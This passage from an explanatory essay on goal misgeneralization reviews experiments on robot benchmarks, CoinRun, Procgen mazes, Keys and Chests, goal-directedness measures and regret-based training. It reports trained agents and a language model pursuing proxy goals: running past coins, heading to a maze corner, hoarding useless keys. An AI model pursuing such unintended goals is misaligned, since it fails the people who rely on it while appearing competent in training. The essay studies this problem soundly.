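By the definition Langosco and colleagues use, this is the best evidence in either paper for a wrong goal. The robot acts competently but achieves the training goal for that scene. It resembles the thermostat that keeps holding 22 °C, except that the robot has been told its new goal.

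Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal, and perhaps none of these models could have grasped the butter where it stood. They had learned to pick up butter, but in other scenes, and they cope badly with objects in unfamiliar places. It is also unclear whether the robot was pursuing the soup at all, because the soup had not moved and a robot replaying a fixed movement would have done the same thing. An experimenter could test this by changing the instruction and moving the soup slightly in the same trial. A robot that adjusted its reach and picked up the soup would be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that closed its gripper on empty air would be replaying a movement.

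When an instruction is drastically reworded, an agent can fail because it misreads the goal signal. In one example, the new wording referred to a dark-coloured dish, and the robot went for the cookies. The robot may have been trying to follow the instruction but misunderstood the language, in which case it would be misleading to call the failure a wrong goal or a lost motor skill.

### More reward, or more variety?

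Training on the success check does not by itself fix the problem. RIPT-VLA starts from OpenVLA-OFT and trains it further using reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks. Its scores in the second table are within 1.5 points of OpenVLA-OFT's in every column. One would expect this if each scene in the extra training had only one instruction, because the robot would then get the same reward whether or not it read the instruction.

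Varied demonstrations help mainly with the kinds of variation they include. Fei and colleagues collected more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds, instruction wording, image noise and clutter, and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Compared with a version trained on all four suites without this variety, success after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success from new starting poses, which the demonstrations did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Fei and colleagues also left out moved targets because their automatic method for generating such demonstrations was unreliable. None of the added variations involved requesting a different object in a familiar scene.

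Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that predicts both how a scene will change and how the robot should act. It reports 87.8% across the benchmark's seven kinds of change, against 85.7% for π0.5. The model scores 96.2% with new starting poses, far above the low scores of 2025, and 91.2% with reworded instructions.

ΔWAM's 91.2% is high enough to show that it makes some use of the instructions. If the scene fixed the task in every suite except Goal, a perfectly skilled robot that ignored the instructions could pass at most about 76% of the reworded tasks, given how many come from each suite. To reach 91.2%, ΔWAM would have to succeed in at least two thirds of the Goal tasks, where the robot has to know which of ten things to do. But every rewording still asks for the original task. Fei and colleagues tested a swapped target in a separate experiment, not as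 one of the benchmark's seven changes, so the 2026 score doesn't show whether the robot would now pick up the butter.

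## CoinRun with the coin moved

A robot that fetches soup when told to fetch butter may only be replaying a memorized movement. CoinRun is better for detecting a wrong goal, because an agent with enough training can run and jump through levels it has never seen, where a memorized route would soon kill it. An experimenter can find out what such an agent is running towards simply by moving the coin away from the right-hand end.

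Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first ran the moved-coin experiment, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The same team reported it again in a conference paper a year later, with Langosco as first author. The 2021 preprint used the term "objective robustness failure". The team later switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had suggested, partly to avoid confusion with badly written reward functions.

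### The experiment

Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on the hard version of Procgen's CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place. The agents had an IMPALA-type network without memory between steps. Each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues had nearly closed the generalization gap in the original game with 16,000 levels, so new layouts alone should have caused little trouble.

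The test levels came from new seeds, and each had its coin at a random place that the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the wall at the end, sometimes bumping into the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues found this behaviour in all ten training runs, each with a different random seed. By comparison, their conference slides show a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the image contrast without moving the coin.

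Lack of memory might explain why the agent doesn't turn back for a coin that has scrolled off the screen, but not why it runs past a coin in plain view. Shah and colleagues also got the same result with a network that had memory.

### Counting the failures

The team counted two outcomes separately to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. In a *failure of capability*, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a *failure of objective*, which they later called goal misgeneralization, the agent reaches the end without getting the coin.

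These categories don't separate the two causes perfectly. An agent that runs past a coin halfway along the level and then dies just before the wall counts as a capability failure, even though it had already skipped the coin. If many agents die late in the level, the count of goal misgeneralization is probably too low.

The two versions of the paper also describe the measurement differently. According to the 2021 version, the team ran the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and recorded both outcomes on those levels. According to the 2022 version, they measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. If the 2022 description is correct, the two percentages have different denominators, and subtracting both from 100 does not give the share of levels in which the agent got the coin.

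### Touching the coin by accident

An agent that runs the whole length of a CoinRun level will often hit the coin by chance. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated, as a baseline, how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. An agent must beat this baseline to show that it is pursuing the coin.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

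Someone who saw only the 59.13% might conclude that the agent usually goes for the coin and sometimes fails. The script's score suggests otherwise. Let a be the share of levels in which a runner touches the coin by accident, and let s be the probability that an agent deliberately collects a coin it would otherwise have missed. Its success rate is then

a + (1 − a)s.

If a is 0.555, a success rate of 0.5913 gives s = 0.0363 / 0.445, or about 8%. This may be an overestimate, because a trained agent avoids monsters and lava better than a random script, so it survives to pass more coins. If avoiding hazards better raised a to 0.59 on its own, s would be almost zero. Armstrong and colleagues consider this plausible. They saw their agent move right past the coin, and in one level it jumped up and down against the end wall with the coin visible behind it.

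The 3.63-point difference is too large to be chance variation between levels, since the standard error of a success rate over 50,000 levels is about 0.2 points. The difference could still vary between training runs.

A baseline with an invisible coin is better than the script because the same policy plays both times and only the coin's visibility changes. The two teams that used one got slightly different results. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly identical rewards with the coin visible and invisible, so it got its coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed somewhat fewer coins than the baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. Their agent may have been slightly attracted to coins. The teams also used different training algorithms, networks and ways of placing the coin.

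Coin placement matters because it affects how often an agent touches the coin by accident. The same agent, with the same goal, might touch half the coins that lie on its path but only a tenth of those on high ledges. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid. The original experiment put the coin in random reachable places, which may have been harder or easier to hit. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that their score was quite different from the one in the original paper. One of that paper's authors told them that the original baseline was different, but that the Armstrong group's scoring method was reasonable. The percentages can be compared only within a study.

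### A few moved coins in training

The team then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. The preprint lists shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%, and the chart in the conference paper extends to 20%. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and higher shares helped further. This is the only experiment in the paper that Langosco and colleagues do not describe as zero-shot, because these agents had seen the kind of level used in the test.

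With the coin moved in 2% of 100,000 levels, or 2,000 levels, an agent that touches 55.5% of the moved coins by accident would lose only about 0.09 points of return per episode (0.02 × 0.445 × 10). It is a little surprising that such a small loss had such a strong effect on training.

The time limit may be part of the reason. When an agent misses the coin and reaches a wall with nothing beside it, the episode doesn't end, and the agent can stay there until the limit of 1,000 steps. Suppose a successful run lasts 50 steps. A runner misses the coin in 0.02 × 0.445 = 0.89% of episodes, which contribute about 8.9 steps per episode on average, compared with 49.6 steps from all the others. The failures are then fewer than 1% of the episodes but about 15% of the steps that the algorithm learns from. During those steps, a random move may occasionally lead back to the coin and a reward. No one seems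 to have tested this explanation. (Whether training notices such rare levels in general is a question that Abdel Sadek and colleagues take up in theory.)

Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin's horizontal position was random between some starting point and the far right, then tested them on several such ranges. They used a different algorithm, V-MPO, and almost 100 million training levels. For each of ten random seeds, they kept the version of the agent that earned the most reward in training and scored it over 1,000 episodes.

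When the coin was always at the end of the training levels, the agent reached the end of the test levels and typically ignored the coin, as in the original experiment. When coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent could get coins placed anywhere. That range is narrow, and positions within it varied in steps of 10%, so on a literal reading the coin lay at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, and a third of the coins were still at the end.

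The agents collected coins in the first four fifths of a level, where they had never seen one in training. If they had learned only to look around near the wall, they would have missed these coins. Both experiments suggest that training levels don't need to resemble test levels closely, as long as running to the end sometimes fails to earn the reward.

### What the agent values

Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent's proxy goal is to move right or to reach the end wall, because both goals produce the same behavior in nearly every test level. In a later revision of the preprint, Koch and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by examining the agent's internals.

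PPO trains two parts together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates V(s), the return that the agent can expect from state s. After each step, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and training makes the action more likely. (In practice, PPO combines the differences from several successive steps.) After training, the actor chooses every action without the critic.

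In ordinary CoinRun, the critic should predict a higher return near the end of the level, because fewer obstacles remain and the reward is close. The end wall and the coin appear together, so a critic that relied on the wall would predict returns as accurately as one that relied on the coin.

Koch and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's predictions. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, including the end, where the coin had always been in training. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar position, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the critic's prediction was about as high when the coin was missing from its familiar place.

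Koch and colleagues also mapped how sensitive the critic's prediction was to each pixel. The prediction was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, and it was occasionally sensitive to the coin, enemies and circular saws. Because it is often unclear whether a highlighted object raises or lowers the prediction, they conclude only that the wall appears more important than the coin, which might still have some influence.

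In a version of the game altered to study the actor, the character could walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked at about the 35th step, when the character was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had learned to go to the place that the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 2.6%.

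The actor's proxy goal was therefore "move right", and the critic's was closer to "be at the wall". An agent's critic is an unreliable guide to its goal, and in this case would have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stay by the wall. Koch and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that this kind of mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values, so correcting the critic might not fix the behaviour.

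The permeable wall was unfamiliar to the agent because every successful training episode ended before the character could go any further. This is good evidence about what this actor does when nothing stops it. The result may also partly reflect habit, since pressing right had almost always been a good action in training.

### Exploring the test levels first

Armstrong and colleagues used their standard agent as a baseline for their own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). ACE is one of a family of techniques that look for several explanations of the same training data and then choose between them. One earlier technique trains a single network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled examples, and penalizes the outputs for agreeing on unlabelled ones.

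The ACE agent first trains normally, on levels with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with the coin at a random place, without receiving any reward information. It moves mainly to the right and saves images from the first 50 steps of each level. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

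The agent can deal with this ambiguity in two ways. A "prudent" version maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards. In the other version, a person looks at one typical high-reward image for each candidate and picks the right one, which gives the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the candidate reward that the person picked. Finally, Armstrong and colleagues tested it on 50,000 different levels:

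| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the script | Share of the script's misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random script that moves right | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The last column divides each agent's gain by the 44.5% of levels in which the script missed the coin. Armstrong and colleagues correctly report that ACE's advantage over the script is more than four times the standard agent's. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. Some of those misses may be deaths rather than pursuit of the wrong goal, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

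The agent's behaviour is better evidence that the goal changed. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another level, with monsters beyond the coin, the standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters mattered.

ACE and the standard agent were not compared on equal terms. The standard agent was tested zero-shot, while ACE first explored and trained on levels from the test distribution and, in its best version, also had an answer from a person. The 50,000 test levels were new to ACE, so it can't have memorized them, but its training had already included levels with coins in unusual places. An agent in real use could often gather such unlabelled experience, so this is a reasonable setting to study, but it is a different problem from the one in the original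 experiment. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrives at its candidate rewards, which makes the result hard for others to check.

The extra training does help show whether the standard agent could have got the coin if its goal had been right. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it can be tuned to perform the task well with little training compared with learning from scratch. The ACE agent's 100,000 extra steps are 0.05% of the 200 million in its standard training. This suggests that the agent already had the skills to reach many of the coins it had missed, though it still misses more than a quarter of the coins after the extra training, which hardly counts as performing the task well.

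### Is the test unfair?

An obvious objection is that nothing in training singled out the coin. Armstrong and colleagues write R for the reward function "get the coin" and R′ for "get to the right", which are equal on the training levels. If a programmer had put R′ into the simulator by mistake, and it gave its reward at the same step as R, training with the same random seed would have produced the same rewards and an identical network. When the coin moves, that network fails if the designer meant R and succeeds if the designer meant R′. The test therefore seems to grade the agent on a choice it had no information to make.

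The sweep results strengthen the objection, since the failure largely disappears when a few training levels contain the missing information. Someone could say that the experimenters withheld a fact and then blamed the agent for not knowing it. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so these examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice. They also describe their CoinRun clips as "cherry-picked" on their video page.

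Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to identify the coin when the coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable in training. They respond that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult. The reward function did define the goal, but its designer would have seen high scores on ordinary new levels and no sign that anything was wrong.

In real use, the correlations that break are rarely ones that the designer chose. Shah and colleagues give two examples from medicine. A skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia detector was more likely to report the disease in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. These systems were classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents, but nobody had deliberately hidden information from them. Their training images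 happened to contain a second feature that predicted the answer.

All ten of the original training runs produced a runner. If training were equally likely to produce a coin-seeker, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. Training therefore consistently favors some goals over others that earn the same reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a summary of a discussion at a summer school, two participants use CoinRun to ask whether training acts as an implicit Occam's razor that selects simple goals.

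Koch and colleagues suspect that agents learn to move right instead of going to the coin because "move as far right as possible" is a very simple rule for choosing actions, though "go to the yellow thing" is also simple. Another possible reason is that the coin is usually off screen until late in the level, while moving right is useful from the first step. This would fit what Langosco and colleagues expect, that agents learn proxies whose reward comes more often.

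A low score on the moved-coin test shouldn't count against the agent the way a failure on ordinary new levels does, because the training rewards gave even a better learner no way to tell that the coin was the goal. The test is a fair measure of which goal a given algorithm and network learn when the rewards are consistent with more than one. Anyone who plans to use such an agent where the coin might move needs to know this.

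The objection is much weaker once some training levels have a randomly placed coin, because R and R′ differ in those levels and an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward. Raising the share of such levels above 2% reduced goal misgeneralization further, so some of the agents trained with 2% were still running past coins, even though doing so had sometimes gone unrewarded in their training.

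## Mazes with the cheese in a corner, and levels with more keys than chests

CoinRun always puts its coin at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues could reveal a proxy goal by changing only the test levels. Procgen's Maze puts the cheese at a random spot, so there they had to narrow the training levels to produce a proxy goal. Following an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, they fixed the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze and used the standard game as the test. In the test mazes, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

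### Why the corner is harder to dismiss as a habit

The CoinRun agent's behaviour could partly reflect a habit of pressing right. Habit is a weaker explanation in Maze, because every maze is new and the route to the corner often leads left or down around a wall. "Go to the upper right corner" therefore describes the mouse's behaviour better than any fixed sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues accordingly describe the CoinRun proxy as a direction and the Maze proxy as a location.

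Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects the squares without creating loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. A mouse going to the corner therefore gets the cheese only if the cheese is on its route. If the route covers 25 of a maze's 100 open squares, the mouse gets the cheese about a quarter of the time.

The team then placed the cheese anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The agent did better on standard mazes as the region grew, but it still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

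This is also surprising compared with the CoinRun results, where moving the coin in 2% of the training levels removed much of the problem. If "size" means side length, a region of size 4 contains 16 squares, and the cheese is in the corner in only about one maze in 16. A mouse that stopped in the corner would miss most of its rewards, but one that went to the upper right area and then looked around would get the cheese every time, with only a small delay. Widening the region rules out going to the corner as a proxy, but leaves a slightly broader one that fits the training mazes just as well. In CoinRun, the randomly placed coins could be anywhere in the level, so there was no broader region for the agent to learn.

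This doesn't explain why Shah and colleagues got good results in CoinRun with coins only in the last fifth of the level. One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent has to run right anyway, and a coin comes into view on the way. In a maze with the cheese at the lower left, the mouse may have to go the other way at the first fork. The two teams also used different training algorithms, which could also account for the difference in results.

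### More keys than chests

In CoinRun and the corner mazes, the proxy matched the goal because of where the designers had put the reward. In Keys and Chests, the agent needs the proxy to reach the goal. Matthew Barnett first suggested this environment in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Procgen's Heist. The agent moves through a maze, where it collects keys and opens chests by touching them. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns reward, but picking up a key earns nothing.

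With K keys and C chests in a level, the agent can open at most

min(K, C)

chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, for example 4 keys and 8 chests, so the agent could open 4. An extra key would have allowed it to open another chest, while an extra chest would have been useless. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With 8 keys and 4 chests the maximum is still 4, but now half the keys are worthless.

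The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

They suggest that the agent learned this goal partly because keys come up more often than rewards. The way PPO learns makes this plausible. When the agent picks up a key in a training level, it receives no reward, but the critic's estimate of future return should rise by roughly the value of one chest, and that rise reinforces picking up keys. This estimate is right in the training levels, where every key leads to a chest, but in the test levels, an agent that still values each key this way will keep collecting them after it has enough.

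Collecting surplus keys does not by itself reduce the agent's return much. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 100-step detour lowers the value of an unopened chest by about 10%, and it doesn't lower the undiscounted return at all if the agent reaches the chest before time runs out. Yet the agent's return was much lower on the many-keys levels than on its training levels. It therefore probably left chests unopened, either because the episode ended or because it was busy with the keys in its inventory. Some of the difference could also arise if the test levels had fewer chests and so offered fewer rewards.

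In the keys-and-chests experiment, only the numbers of keys and chests changed between training and test. In every level, opening a chest earns reward and the objects lie in a randomly generated maze. This is therefore a change of starting state, and a policy that collects the keys it needs and opens the chests does well in both kinds of level. The proxy, collecting keys, is also partly right because the agent needs keys to open chests, whereas a mouse in a standard maze gains nothing from the corner itself. The agent's mistake is to continue collecting keys after they stop being useful.

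Keys can attract an agent that was never rewarded for using them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, small mazes in text form and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

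### Is there a goal at all?

A mouse that goes to the corner and a mouse that wanders aimlessly both miss the cheese. A person watching can usually tell them apart, but a definition of goal misgeneralization needs a rule for doing so. Langosco and colleagues adopted the rule proposed in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

Orseau and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can be explained either mechanically or by its beliefs and desires, and that each explanation suits some systems better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when it is described by a rule from inputs to actions,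 and an *agent* when it is described by the goal it optimizes. They use Bayes' rule to calculate which description better explains a path.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a mouse takes 10 steps, each in one of four directions, and then stops. There are 100 places it might be trying to reach, all equally likely, and its path is the only shortest route to one of them. If the mouse is a perfect agent, the probability of seeing this path is 1/100. If it is a device that moves at random, the probability is 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mouse is an agent is

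0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00000095) ≈ 0.9999.

Short paths are weak evidence of a goal. If the path were two steps long, the random device would produce it with probability 1/16, and the same calculation would give 0.14.

The full version considers many goals and many devices. Writing τ for the path, R for a possible reward function and d for a possible device, Langosco and colleagues define

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

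p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

Each η is a *prior*, the weight that an observer gives to a goal or device before seeing the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths in the test environment. The same method can estimate which goal the policy pursues, because

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

Orseau and colleagues allow for imperfect agents by assuming that an agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and they average over values of ε. In one example, a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the calculation still classified it as an agent. It classified systems as devices if they ran in circles or turned whenever they met a wall. It gave a probability of 0.92 that a system moving at random for 100 steps was a device, since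 neither description explains random movement well.

### The four cases in the grid world

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were all the accessible squares. The devices could react only to the kind of square in front of them and to their own last move. The team did not train any agents for this test, and instead generated four kinds of path:

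- **Ordinary:** the path goes by the shortest route from a random start to the fixed place where the goal always was in training.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the real goal is now somewhere else, but the path still goes by the shortest route to the old place.
- **Capability failure:** the policy has memorized one route. From a new start it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the old route, which it then follows.
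- **Robust:** the path goes by the shortest route to the goal, wherever it is.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing path, the difference of 15.9 corresponds to odds of about 8 million to one in favour of an agent. For the capability failure, the odds are about 14 to one against one, which is close to the result for the random walk in the earlier paper. The calculation doesn't distinguish the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one, since both are clearly agents, but the misgeneralizing policy's low reward does.

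This shows that the formula works when the candidate goals include the right one and the paths are either direct or mostly random, but trained networks behave less neatly. The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. In a single fixed grid, a device with access to its position could follow a table such as "at this square, go up" and reach the corner from anywhere. Whether the observer would still favor the agent explanation would then depend on the priors. The table would be useless in a new maze, which is another reason the corner-seeking mouse is a good case.

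CoinRun is a more doubtful case. "Press right, and jump when something is in the way" is a reactive rule, much like turning at walls, which Orseau and colleagues classified as the behaviour of a device. If the CoinRun agent were also classified as a device, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would not meet the formal definition. The agent runs past coins either way, but the doubt about how to classify it shows how much the definition depends on the list of alternatives.

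Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation takes a lot of computation in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since systems with several agents don't fit it naturally. One way to find out how an agent with goal R would behave is to train one on R. Each of their training runs took 30 hours of graphics processor time, so covering 1,000 candidate goals at that rate would take one processor almost three and a half years.

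### Later measures

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the long list of devices with a single comparison, random behaviour. For a candidate goal U, they find the model of an imperfect U-seeker that best predicts the policy's actions, and subtract the accuracy of random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

Here π_β is a policy that pursues U more or less reliably depending on β, and |A| is the number of actions. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

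When the goal is unknown, the method can search over reward functions represented by a neural network instead of listing goals one by one. That is a step towards larger environments, but MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on a 4 by 10 grid and say it may be intractable in larger grids. The method also scores a policy on the situations the policy meets. In the corner mazes, seeking cheese and seeking the corner lead to the same moves, so both goals would get the same score. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to compare their scores on standard mazes.

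Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a classifier to recognize goal-directed policies, which takes much less computation. In their small decision problems, it learned to separate policies that were optimal for some reward function from random ones. A version for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, only distinguished models trained on a few words of each text from models trained on every word. Neither test identifies the goal that a system pursues.

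The measure in Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, does run on large models, and it separates goal pursuit from skill. It compares a system's return with what the system could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best within ability] − E[R_random]).

Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in 30% of test mazes, random movement gets it in 10%, and separate tests of the mouse's maze-running suggest it could get the cheese in 90%. Its score is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, so lack of skill can't explain most of its failures. In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models this way, on tasks such as building the tallest tower from blocks whose heights the model had to measure. Most models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements than when they only had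 to estimate a height. The researcher has to specify the goal in advance, so a low score for cheese would not show that the mouse was after the corner.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to read from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity what the model took each square of its maze to be, and it got around 70% of squares right. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% on average were optimal in the maze reconstructed from the model's activity, so many of the mistakes could come from a wrong picture of the maze instead of a missing goal. Some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four moves are often optimal in open space. Overall, the reconstructed mazes predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real ones did (82.5% compared with about 87%). But a similar tool could show whether the Procgen mouse registers the cheese and passes it by, or never registers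 it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They object, among other things, that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that eats cheese might want this piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry. The corner mazes have the same problem, because "the corner", "the upper right quarter" and "up and to the right" predict many of the same paths. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. Orseau and colleagues themselves call their probability subjective.

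This is a good objection to using a single number to measure how goal-directed a system is. It is weaker against the Maze experiment, which only has to establish whether "corner" or "cheese" better predicts where the mouse goes. Any maze with the cheese well away from the corner and off the route to it can help decide that, and Procgen's standard generator can produce an unlimited number of them.

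## Training when few levels separate the goal from its proxy

Training mazes with the cheese away from the corner can also push a mouse towards the right goal, but a designer who doesn't suspect a proxy may include only a few of them by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how rare these levels can be before training stops correcting the proxy, and whether a different training objective works better when they are rare.

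### Two objectives

Let V(π; θ) be the average discounted return of a policy π in a level θ. The policy's *regret* in that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

If the best mouse would earn 0.98 in a maze and another mouse earns 0.30, the second mouse's regret is 0.68. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every mouse earns 0 and has a regret of 0. For a distribution Λ over levels, V(π; Λ) and G(π; Λ) are the averages over that distribution.

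Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes a training distribution and looks for the policy with the highest average return. This is the *maximum expected value* objective:

maximize over π: V(π; Λ_train).

The *minimax expected regret* objective, which the statistician Leonard Savage wrote about in 1951, replaces the fixed distribution with the worst one for each policy:

minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

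An algorithm that selects training levels can act as an adversary by picking the levels where the policy falls furthest short.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum of either objective, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy that scores within a tolerance ε of the optimum and ask whether any of them pursues a proxy goal.

They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and call a level *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

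### Why a good average can hide a proxy goal

The first theorem concerns maximum expected value. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best intended return there. The proof constructs such a policy and adds up its losses:

1. In each distinguishing level, the policy does something that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C. The definition guarantees that this is possible. In all other levels, it does anything that is optimal for the proxy.
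2. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing training levels, because whatever is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal.
3. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing training level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Those levels are a share α of the total, so the average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so the average loss is more than βC.

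Suppose 1 in 1,000 training levels distinguishes the goal from its proxy, and the best return in every level is 1. A policy that pursues the proxy gets 0 in the distinguishing levels and 1 in the rest. Its average return is 0.999, so its average loss is 0.001, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. If every deployment level is distinguishing, the same policy gets 0.

Raising α above ε reduces the problem gradually. A policy that loses a fraction x of the return in distinguishing levels, and nothing elsewhere, has an average loss of αx, which is within the tolerance as long as x ≤ ε/α. With ε = 0.01, a mouse may miss the cheese in a fifth of the distinguishing levels if they make up 5% of all levels, and in a tenth of them if they make up 10%.

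The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. Policies that send the mouse to the cheese also fall within the tolerance, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately do not model what makes a network learn one policy instead of another.

### Why the worst case exposes it

Under minimax expected regret, an adversary can respond to the same proxy policy by choosing only distinguishing levels, which gives the policy an expected regret of 1. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a worst-case regret of 0. The proxy policy therefore falls outside a tolerance of 0.01, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution.

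The second theorem generalizes this by showing that every policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best possible average return in deployment. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0, because the policy observes the level and a single policy can act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in deployment.

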